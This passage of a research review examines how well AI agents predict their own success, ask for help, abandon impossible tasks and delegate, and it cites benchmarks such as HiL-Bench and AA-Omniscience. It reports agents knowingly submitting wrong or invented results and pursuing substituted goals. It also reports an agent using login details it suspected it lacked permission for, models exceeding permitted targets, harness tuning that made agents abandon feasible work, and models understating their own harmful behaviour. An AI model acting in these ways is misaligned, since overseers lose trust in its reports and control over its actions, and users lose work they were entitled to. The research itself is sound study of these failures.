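The same error doesn't change the decision when the stakes are very uneven. If success gains 9 and failure loses 1, the threshold is 0.1, and the agent should attempt the task whether its chance of success is 0.8 or 0.4. If the stakes are reversed, the threshold is 0.9, and it should decline in both cases. Overconfidence leads to a bad decision only when the threshold lies between the true and the believed probability. On an open-ended goal, $L$ can be hard to estimate, since it may include weeks of work done before anyone notices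 the failure.

### Early results on short questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found early and fairly hopeful evidence that models can predict their own success. They tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters on questions with known answers. In one method, the model answered a question and then estimated the probability that its answer was true. Larger models did better at this, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall.

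In the other method, the researchers trained a model to estimate whether it could answer a question before it tried. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. After training on trivia alone, the largest model was well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.86. Its AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.62 on maths word problems. The model was often poorly calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question, and it mostly underestimated its chance of answering correctly.

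Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models that had learned only to predict text, and they read the probabilities directly from the network. Developers now also train models heavily with reinforcement learning, most researchers ask models to state their estimates in words, and the tasks can take dozens of steps. Kadavath and colleagues did notice that a model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, though one fixed adjustment to its probabilities largely corrected this. In later experiments on coding tasks, models have mostly overestimated their chances of success, and more capable models haven't reliably done so less.

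### Paying for overconfidence

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran the most complete test of whether models can predict their success on practical tasks, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

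Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Most models were better than chance at telling apart the tasks they would complete and the tasks they would fail. More capable Llama and GPT models showed no clear improvement over weaker ones. More capable Claude models overestimated themselves less and told the tasks apart better, but most Claude models were still worse at telling them apart than several Llama and GPT models.

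In the second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. For each contract it accepted, the model earned $1 if its code was correct and lost $1 if it was incorrect. Half the contracts were for tasks it could solve, so accepting all of them or declining all of them would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model could see all its earlier contracts and results, and the researchers prompted it to treat failures as a sign of overconfidence.

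The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from failure, accepting fewer contracts over time, and their profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate and roughly broke even. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, so general ability didn't determine which models learned.

Discrimination improved only slightly, even in the models that learned. They made more money mainly by becoming choosier. Suppose a model accepts only the half of the contracts it rates highest, and 65% of those succeed. It then earns $0.5 \times (0.65 - 0.35)$, or 15 cents per contract offered, without ranking them any better than before.

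The models mostly acted on their own estimates, accepting a contract when their estimated chance of success was above a fairly steady threshold. Their poor decisions therefore came mainly from inaccurate estimates. All the models acted as if losing a dollar mattered more than gaining one, which raises the threshold above one half. For example, a model that accepts only contracts it rates above 80% treats a loss as four times as important as an equal gain. This caution can make up for overconfidence. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the time, which was the right proportion, although it still overestimated its chances.

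In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 SWE-bench tasks. Each could make up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated its chance of success again after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the task.

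The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would go on to solve, which at first made them better at distinguishing those tasks from the ones they would fail. Then their confidence slowly rose on the tasks they would fail, and the improvement disappeared. Only four of the ten models distinguished the two groups significantly better after submitting their work than after the first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

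The experiments didn't test people on the same tasks, so they don't show whether programmers would be better at predicting their own success. Barkan and colleagues point to work by Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which models could tell their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people could, or better.

### Estimates from newer agents

Models from late 2025 were still overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three of these models attempt 100 harder software repairs. A separate copy of the same model then read the code and the finished repair, without running anything, and estimated the chance that the repair worked.

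| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Seeing the repair didn't seem to help. All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures when they had seen only the task and the original code, though the differences were within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the model from how hard the task is.

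Estimates made partway through a task fell as the work went on, whereas the Sonnet models' estimates rose in the earlier experiment. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. But estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop was almost useless for predicting failure. The difference between the experiments may be due to the prompt, which included an instruction to look for signs of confusion.

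Telling the models to look for bugs before giving their estimates reduced the overestimate by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs equally, and a standard correction based on past results improved calibration much more than the instruction did. For the other two models, the estimates fell further on bad repairs, which would mean they got better at distinguishing good repairs from bad ones, but the sample was too small to be sure.

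At first glance, stronger models seem to assess themselves better. In *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026), three models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 points on the easier of two benchmarks. Two 9-billion-parameter models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points, and both had worse Brier scores than if they had answered 50% every time.

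However, GLM-5.2 solved 73% of those tasks, so it couldn't have overestimated its success rate by more than 27 points. Adding each model's overestimate to its success rate gives average estimates between about 77% and 86% for the three models, although their success rates ranged from 42% to 73%. GLM-5.2 may look well calibrated partly because it succeeds often enough to come close to the high estimates that weaker models also give.

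A model's estimate of its own success sometimes reflects that model's ability, but not reliably. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another, GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B estimated 18% and succeeded once.

### Do models know something about themselves that others don't?

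A model could predict its success just by judging how hard a task looks, and any other model could do the same. Researchers use the term *privileged knowledge* for information about a model that only the model itself has. To test for it, they compare a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about the same model.

Kadavath and colleagues found a small advantage for self-prediction when they compared two similar models. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found essentially none in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict which exam questions Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. A record of past results helped more. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the results of eight models predicted correctness better than Llama 3 70B's own confidence did.

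Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide privileged knowledge. Different models tend to get the same questions right, so signs that one model will succeed also help to predict whether others will. They therefore looked at questions that one model got right and another got wrong, and trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success from *hidden states*, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a question. On factual questions, classifiers using the model's own hidden states did about 5% better than those using another model's, but in maths they had no advantage.

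A model may therefore have some private information about whether it can recall a fact, but the experiment didn't test whether the model can put this information into words. The lack of an advantage in maths is also a bad sign for agents, since long tasks depend more on reasoning than on recalling single facts.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested models' verbal statements, mostly about their conduct. They measured how often each of 12 model configurations did something in different situations, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked the models to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predictions and the measurements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

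| Prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, given its own past results | +0.19 |
| A different model, given the same past results | +0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, given the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The average behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

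The outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, had a statistically significant advantage (+0.28 versus +0.19). The models also did no better with their own past results than with another model's. Asking a model about AI agents in general worked about as well as asking it about itself, and removed much of the bias in its own favour. On average, models reported rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

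How often a model gives in to a user doesn't show whether it can finish a job, but one of the nine tests did measure ability across subjects. On that test, the average results of other models correlated at +0.83 with the model's own. Only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so self-knowledge could add little. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a task will therefore usually learn more from how it and similar agents did on such tasks than from asking it. ADeLe takes this approach, predicting success from a task's demands and a model's past results.

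### Comparisons with people, and limits that shift

*AwarenessBench* appears to show that people know their limits much better than models do. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models and gave a smaller version of the test to 36 engineers, PhD students and high-school students. The median model scored 18.1% below the weakest human group on metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and 50.6% below it on self-awareness, but scored above the best group on social awareness.

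Only parts of these scores concern predicting success. One part compares stated confidence with accuracy on very hard science and general-knowledge questions. Another follows each answer with the question "Do you think you know how to solve this problem?" and measures how often the reply matches the result. Someone who gets 95% of the questions wrong and always says no would score 95% on this part without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. High-school students may therefore have found it easier to judge themselves on such questions than did models that could answer some of them.

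Part of the 50.6% self-awareness gap between people and models also has nothing to do with knowing what one can do. The human comparison used only two of the benchmark's four self-awareness tests, and one of those tested whether people recognise their own writing. Li and colleagues set people's score on that test at 100% after a pilot. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that people predict their own success better than models do.

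In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had five models from 2024 write tasks that the models believed they could or could not do, then gave the same models a sample of these tasks to attempt. A consistent model would attempt the tasks it had called feasible and decline the others for the reason it had originally given. Even the best model did this only about 80% of the time.

The direction of the error depended on the kind of limit. When a task required expertise or heavy computation, models mostly erred by calling it feasible and then declining it. When information was missing or the request was vague, they more often called the task infeasible and then answered it anyway. The researchers didn't check whether the tasks were really feasible, so the results measure consistency rather than accuracy. A model can be consistently wrong, and one that answers a task it had called infeasible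 may have underestimated itself or given a bad answer.

### Denying an ability

A model can also underestimate its chance of success and decline work it could have done. Suppose success gains 1, failure loses 1, and the true chance of success is 0.8. A model that believes its chance is 0.4 will decline and give up an expected gain of 0.6.

Claude Opus 4.5 greatly underestimated its own arithmetic ability in an informal experiment posted on an online forum. The user asked it to multiply pairs of numbers by hand, with 3 to 14 digits each. It rated its chances at 92% for three digits and under 0.5% for eight or more. It solved the first four of 12 problems and gave up on the rest. When the user told it to give every problem full effort and check each answer with a second method, it solved all 12, including some it had given less than a 1% chance. The user reports similar underestimates from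 GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

The experiment suggests that a model can sometimes deny an ability it has, but it doesn't show how common this is. It covered one narrow skill, with four runs per test, and the user discarded one outlying result. The instructions also changed several things at once, including a statement that another copy of the model had solved everything, so it is unclear which change mattered. The user couldn't rule out that GPT and Gemini had used hidden computation. The first low estimates were also fairly accurate about what Claude would do under those instructions, since it did give up.

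More systematic evidence suggests that models underestimate their chances in coding less often than they overestimate them. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, 62% of models' estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of their estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. Kadavath and colleagues' model underestimated its chances on new kinds of question, which suggests that the balance between overestimates and underestimates depends on the task and on how researchers obtain the estimate.

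Underestimates may also be harder to correct, because an agent that keeps turning down a kind of work never gets evidence that it could do it. In the contract experiment, a model received feedback on its success only for the tasks it accepted.

### Why self-assessment might fail

One possible cause is that models learn mostly from text written before they existed, which describes people, other AI systems or older versions of the same model. A model may therefore learn accurately what AI assistants are generally like but not how it differs from them. Blandfort and Pawar propose this explanation for their results, and Li and colleagues similarly suggest that training data contains too little about the models themselves. Neither team tested the idea. It could explain why a model denies a recently acquired ability, but not why most models overestimate their abilities, since descriptions of weaker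 systems should lead models to underestimate them.

Training models on accurate information about themselves has so far had limited benefits. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour the records covered, but the improvement didn't extend broadly to other kinds. The training also changed the behaviour itself, so the models' predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

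Another hypothesis is that models forecast badly because training seldom rewards accurate forecasts. An agent that passes a test usually earns the same reward whether it expected to pass or not. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested part of this by adding a reward for accuracy. At each step, an agent with 7 billion parameters stated its confidence $c$ that it would complete the task. If $Y$ is 1 for eventual success and 0 for failure, the extra reward was based on

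$$1-(c-Y)^2.$$

When the true chance of success is $p$, this reward averages $1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$, which is highest when $c$ equals $p$. If the true chance is 0.4, an agent that claims 0.8 gets an average reward of 0.60, while one that claims 0.4 gets 0.76. Overconfidence now lowers the agent's average reward even when it doesn't change what the agent does.

On recorded attempts at a web-shopping task, the model's forecasts separated successes from failures no better than chance before training (AUROC 0.50), and only slightly better after training that rewarded only the task and the answer format (0.56). With six different rewards for forecasting, AUROC rose to between 0.82 and 0.88. In live household tasks, the average gap between confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

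The agent's improvement on recorded attempts may have come partly from a simple clue, which is that attempts that drag on are more likely to fail. In two of three environments, a formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success at least as well as the trained agent did. After Hathidara removed the effect of this clue, the agent's confidence still helped predict success. In the live tasks, the agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to detect that a particular attempt was going wrong, which it would need to do to stop or change course in time.

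These results show that a reward for forecasting can improve a small agent's self-assessment. It would take a similar experiment on the leading models to show that the lack of such a reward makes them overconfident.

The reward also depends on knowing whether each attempt succeeded. For a goal like "make this product better", no program checks this, so an agent would have to learn to predict its own success on bounded tasks and apply that skill to open-ended ones. Xiao and colleagues found that a predictor trained on one set of questions could still rank answers well on another, but needed results from about 5% of the new set to correct its probabilities. If agents behave the same way, people may have to grade a sample of an agent's open-ended work before they can trust its stated chances of success on such work.

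## Stopping or asking when a task cannot be done as given

An agent may have all the skills a task requires and still be unable to complete it as given. Suppose the agent investigating why customers left finds that the marketing team counts anyone who logged in this year as a customer, while the finance team counts only people who paid last month. The two definitions give different answers, and the agent can't tell from skill alone which one the manager meant. Other requests are contradictory, or impossible to meet, such as a request for a comparison with records the company never kept.

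To handle a task that cannot be done as given, an agent has to notice the problem, ask or stop, and keep to a sound decision when someone questions it. An agent can succeed at one of these steps and still fail at the next.

### Tasks with planted gaps

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents ask for information they can't find themselves. The researchers, at Scale AI, took 300 tasks from two existing benchmarks. Half were software repairs, and half were questions to answer by writing an SQL database query. Annotators planted three to five *blockers* in each task. About 42% were missing information, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. One task is to count "quick pit stops", but "quick" isn't defined. Another is to find patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

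The annotators couldn't use a blocker that an experienced programmer would guess, such as the usual number of retries. The researchers kept a task only if models almost never passed it without help and at least one model passed about 90% of the time when given all the missing information. An agent usually has to start work before it can find the blockers. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the SQL request but not explore the database, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

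The agent can ask questions through a tool called ask_human, which stands in for a well-informed colleague. A language model compares each question with the list of planted blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing information. If it targets none of them or is too broad, the tool returns only "irrelevant question".

The score for asking combines precision $P$, the share of questions that target a blocker, with recall $R$, the share of blockers that the agent resolves:

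$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking five questions, one of them irrelevant, scores 80%. If it asks 50 questions to resolve the same four blockers, and 46 of them are irrelevant, it scores 14.5%.

Each model had three attempts at each task. The table shows the share of tasks it solved at least once:

| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
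|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop is so steep partly because a single unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the SQL blockers. If a task has four and the agent's chances on each are independent, it would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. The researchers also chose tasks that agents can't pass by guessing. The results therefore show how agents handle seriously incomplete requests, but not how much this weakness affects ordinary work. The study also has no human scores for comparison.

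Later models did better on the software tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of them, up from 1% for GPT-5.4, and resolved about twice as many blockers. It solved 27% of the SQL tasks, still fewer than Opus 4.6. These models date from the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted.

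### Submitting a result the agent knows is wrong

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 records of failed attempts. In one group of failures, the agent pursued the wrong goal, made something up, or knowingly submitted a bad result. Within this group, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 failed in different ways on SQL tasks.

Claude often recognised that it couldn't complete the task and submitted an answer anyway. It did this in 9 of its 20 failures of this kind when it had no way to ask, and in 8 of 20 when it had the ask_human tool. In a typical case, Claude reasoned that the task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. It was the only model in the study that stated outright that a task couldn't be done.

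GPT-5.4 more often substituted a different goal and pursued it confidently. It did so in 11 of its 15 failures of this kind without the tool and in 15 of 21 with it. For example, when asked to find mentorship badges, it searched for any badge. On another task, it based its query on a column called "economic_resilience" even though the documentation stated that the database had no such column.

The two models need different remedies. Reminding an agent that it may ask won't help if it hasn't noticed that anything is missing. An agent that has noticed needs a reason to stop, and it has little reason if the harness accepts only a finished query. But the samples are small, and the models differ only in degree, since about half of Claude's failures in this group also came from pursuing the wrong goal. For both models, most failures fell outside this group and came from faulty reasoning.

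### Knowing, acting and holding

A benchmark with only blocked tasks can't detect an agent that gives up too readily. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, therefore tested agents on both blocked and feasible tasks. They define agentic self-awareness as the agreement between an agent's judgement of whether a task is feasible, how it acts on that judgement, and how it responds when asked to reconsider. A task is feasible if the instructions and surroundings allow an agent to complete it properly. An agent can judge a feasible task correctly, attempt it and still fail for lack of skill.

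The Salesforce researchers changed tasks from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) and $\tau^2$-bench (retail customer service). They made some impossible, for example by asking an agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. They gave others conflicting or incomplete requirements. A third kind, called *traps*, looked feasible until the agent read a particular file or record. The researchers kept the original tasks as feasible controls.

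To pass a blocked task, the agent has to meet all of these conditions:

- It identifies the block.
- It doesn't invent a result.
- It formally abandons the task.
- It gives the correct reason for abandoning it.
- It writes the notice of abandonment itself.

The researchers added the last condition because the agent could otherwise get credit for something the harness did. In one trial, the harness wrote all the notices automatically, so a simple count would have credited the agent with abandoning 53 of 64 blocked tasks.

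In a baseline test on the command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the block in 54 of 64 cases (84.4%) but met the full standard in only 26 (40.6%). In 28 cases, it noticed the block but didn't respond as required. Some of these failures may be minor, such as stopping correctly but giving an incomplete reason. Still, the result resembles Claude's behaviour on HiL-Bench and suggests that better detection alone won't make agents stop.

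The researchers next tried to improve the agent's behaviour by changing its harness but not the model. In each of eight rounds, an automated search proposed three changes to the prompts and control software and kept the best version. One search that considered only blocked tasks raised the share of command-line tasks that met the full standard from 45.3% to 93.8%, measured on the same tasks that it used to choose the harness.

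On new retail tasks, the agent did no better with the harness chosen this way. It met the standard on 8 of 32 blocked tasks, the same as with the original harness, but completed only 9 of 32 feasible ones, down from 19. A second search counted success on both kinds of task. With the harness chosen by that search, the agent met the standard on 10 blocked tasks and completed 19 feasible ones. Each result comes from a single run, so the two extra successes on blocked tasks could be luck. The drop from 19 to 9 is larger, and it shows why a developer who wants an agent to stop more often should also check how much useful work it still completes.

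Traps were the hardest kind of block. With the harness from the second search, the agent correctly abandoned 24% of the retail traps used in the search, compared with about two thirds of retail tasks whose block was visible earlier. It abandoned none of 11 new retail traps. This is a serious weakness for open-ended goals, where an agent often discovers what is missing only after days of work.

To test whether the agent holds to its judgement, the researchers asked it once, in neutral terms, to reconsider. On retail tasks, it corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgements about feasibility and abandoned only 2.5% of its right ones. On command-line tasks, of the runs in which the agent had stopped, 13% failed the full standard after the question. Some of those runs may never have met it, because the researchers applied a looser standard before the question. A neutral question also puts far less pressure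 on an agent than a manager who insists three times that the records must exist.

### Going beyond what the task allows

An agent that keeps working on a task it can't complete may do something worse than submit a bad answer. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent acknowledged that it might not have permission to use some exposed login details, but the activity continued. OpenAI listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the patterns that contributed to the incident.

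OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its products, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. That is a large improvement between models released within months of each other. But an agent could avoid every forbidden system and still submit an invented result instead of reporting that the task is impossible.

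### A rule with a guarantee

A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave may see two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a rule for deciding when a robot should ask. The user chooses a target success rate, and the rule guarantees it under certain assumptions.

A language model first proposes four next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question with these five options, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. These confidences don't have to be accurate, because a statistical method called *conformal prediction* uses past cases to set the threshold below which the robot can rule out an option.

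For this calibration, people label the correct option in $N$ example scenarios. If $f_i$ is the model's confidence in the correct option in scenario $i$, that scenario's score is

$$\kappa_i = 1 - f_i,$$

so a high score means that the model gave the right answer little weight. The program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil,$$

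where $\epsilon$ is the failure rate the user will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is $\hat{q}$, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least $1-\hat{q}$.

Suppose there are 400 scenarios and the user wants 85% success. Then $401 \times 0.85$ is 340.85, so the program takes the 341st score. If this is 0.93, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.07. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.62, the metal bowl 0.30 and each of the other three options at most 0.05, two options remain and the robot asks which bowl to use. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.95, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead.

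The method works because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The chance that its score is no higher than the 341st is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This figure is an average over all the sets of 400 scenarios the researchers might have collected, and any one set could be unrepresentative. Being 99% sure of reaching 85% with a single set requires a target of about 89%, which means using the 357th score. Using the higher score lowers the confidence threshold, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

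For a task with several steps, the calibration uses the model's lowest confidence in a correct action at any step. If the model's confidences in three correct actions are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the whole sequence gets a score of 0.4. A threshold low enough to keep the action at 0.4 will also keep the other two.

The guarantee holds if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, the person always answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the action it selects. It applies to the success rate over many scenarios, not to any single one. If the model's confidences are poor, the guarantee still holds, but more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. In experiments with simulated and real robots, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

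Later work applied the approach to more complicated settings. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), for example, uses it to plan for several robots at once. It is harder to see how the approach could apply to a goal like "make this product better". Someone would need hundreds of comparable projects with the correct next action labelled at each step. A manager who hasn't decided what matters most also can't be relied on to give the right answer when asked.

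### Why models guess

Benchmark scores can encourage guessing, just as training does when it gives no reward for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, objects that most factual benchmarks reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones, which gives models and their developers an incentive to attempt every question. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. If it guesses, it averages 64 correct answers and 36 wrong ones, and scores higher than a model that answers the same 60 correctly and declines the rest.

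The firm's own benchmark, AA-Omniscience, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives zero for declining, so a model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. With this scoring, the model that guesses scores 28 and the one that declines scores 60.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, the lowest of any model, and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

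The penalty changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score was only 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly, roughly two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, although its figures imply that it answered slightly under 60% correctly. A low hallucination rate isn't enough for a high net score, because a model that declined every question would score zero on both.

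Guessing on factual questions doesn't predict how well an agent asks for help on a task. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more*, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Yet on HiL-Bench, GPT-5.5 solved 29% of all tasks and Opus 4.7 solved 27%, and GPT-5.5 asked more precise questions. A comparison of two models is weak evidence, but the two situations differ. A model answering a factual question without tools can only answer or decline, whereas an agent can investigate first and then ask about what it couldn't find. Artificial Analysis also points out that an attempt that might fail can be useful in coding, where a programmer can test the result and discard it.

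### The cost of asking too often

Each question takes up someone's time. If an agent's best assumption has a probability $q$ of being wrong, a wrong assumption costs $L$ and a question costs $c$, then asking is worthwhile when

$$qL > c.$$

Suppose a manager needs five minutes to answer an agent's question, and a wrong assumption would waste three hours of a colleague's work. The agent should ask if its chance of being wrong is above about 3%. But 50 such questions would take the manager more than four hours, which may be longer than the job would take without an agent. If a mistake would waste only a few minutes of computing, the agent should usually make an assumption and tell the manager what it assumed.

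On HiL-Bench, asking too few questions usually hurt agents more than asking too many. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, and 36% of them targeted a blocker. GPT-5.4 asked 1.7, and 54% of them did, but Gemini solved twice as many tasks. Ask-F1 can hide this difference. If a task has four blockers, an agent that resolves two of them with two questions and then stops has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. An agent that asks eight questions and resolves all four has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. Both score 67%, but only the second can complete the task.

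A developer training an agent to ask questions also has to decide how much to reward useful questions and penalise unhelpful ones. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, giving it 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They also gave it a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had asked about. In a task with four blockers, a good question is therefore worth 0.55, so asking increases the reward on average whenever the chance of hitting a new blocker is above about 15%. This scheme favours asking, which suits tasks that always contain blockers but could lead an agent to ask needless questions on clear ones.

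The training improved both precision and recall on new tasks, and the model also completed more of them. Training on SQL tasks improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. The skill of asking can therefore carry over between kinds of work, at least in a model of this size. But the reward depended on a list of blockers people had written in advance, and nobody has such a list for an open-ended goal.

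## Requesting tools, stronger models and other help

An agent may need help even when a request is clear. The agent investigating why customers left may know exactly which customers to count but be unable to read the scanned cancellation letters or open the billing records. A stronger model might be able to read the letters, but only a person with the right authority can open the records. Before asking for either kind of help, the agent has to judge that it is worth the time or money it would take.

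### When help is worth its cost

Let $p_0$ be the agent's chance of success alone, $p_1$ its chance with help, $V$ the value of success and $c$ the cost of the help. The agent should ask when

$$(p_1 - p_0)V > c.$$

Suppose the agent has a 0.4 chance of succeeding alone and a 0.8 chance with help. If success is worth 1 and asking for help subtracts 0.2, the agent can expect 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 by asking and 0.4 by working alone.

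If the agent is overconfident and estimates its chance of succeeding alone at 0.7, help seems to add only 0.1. The agent then works alone and loses 0.2 on average. Any estimate above 0.6 has the same effect in this example. An underconfident agent wastes help. If its true chance alone is 0.75 but it believes the chance is 0.4, it gives up 0.2 for an improvement of 0.05.

To decide whether to request help, an agent needs to estimate how much the help would raise its chance of success, not just how likely it is to succeed alone. Suppose requesting help carries a penalty of 0.2. An agent whose chance would rise from 0.1 to 0.15 shouldn't request it, even though it will almost certainly fail. An agent whose chance would rise from 0.7 to 0.95 should, even though it would probably succeed by itself.

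If failure also causes a loss $L$, help makes success more likely and the loss less likely, so the condition becomes $(p_1 - p_0)(V + L) > c$. An agent should therefore ask for help more readily before emailing 10,000 customers than before drafting one email for someone to check.

### Handing a question to a stronger model

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave models a simple version of this choice. Before answering a question, a model had to either take it on or delegate it to a more powerful model. The researchers tested six model families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, on 490 maths problems ranging from school exercises to competition questions. Every model chose to take on a larger share of the problems than it solved correctly in a separate test.

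A model that keeps more problems than it can solve isn't necessarily overconfident. If it has a 60% chance of solving each problem, it might reasonably keep them all and solve 60%. Keeping nearly everything is harder to justify in the programming results, where two small Qwen models delegated at most two of 722 problems, although they solved no more than 17% of the hardest ones.

To teach models to choose better, the researchers had each model attempt every training problem five times. They labelled a maths problem solvable if at least one attempt was right, but required three right answers for multiple-choice science questions, where guessing is easier. The maths label is generous, since a problem that a model solves only one time in five would still be labelled solvable about two times in three.

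They then used GRPO, giving a reward of 1 when the model's choice matched the label and −1 when it didn't. The Qwen models kept almost every problem, so most groups of rollouts would have provided no training signal. To avoid this, the researchers started with problems on which the model sometimes made each choice. Without that warm-up, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model still kept 484 of the 490 test problems after training.

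The table shows the results for maths. The score is *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for kept and delegated problems. A Qwen3-4B that kept every problem would score 0.43. "Ability retained" compares a model's accuracy at solving problems before and after training.

| Model | Score before training | Score after reinforcement learning | Ability retained | Score after fine-tuning on labels | Ability retained |
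|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 98.8% | 0.40 | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 100.7% | 0.41 | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 100.9% | 0.73 | 84.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 101.9% | 0.30 | 2.1% |

Fine-tuning on the bare labels often destroyed the ability the model was supposed to assess. The smaller models learned to predict which problems they could solve before fine-tuning, but lost the ability to solve them. Fine-tuning on labels with written reasons did less damage, but reinforcement learning usually produced better choices as well.

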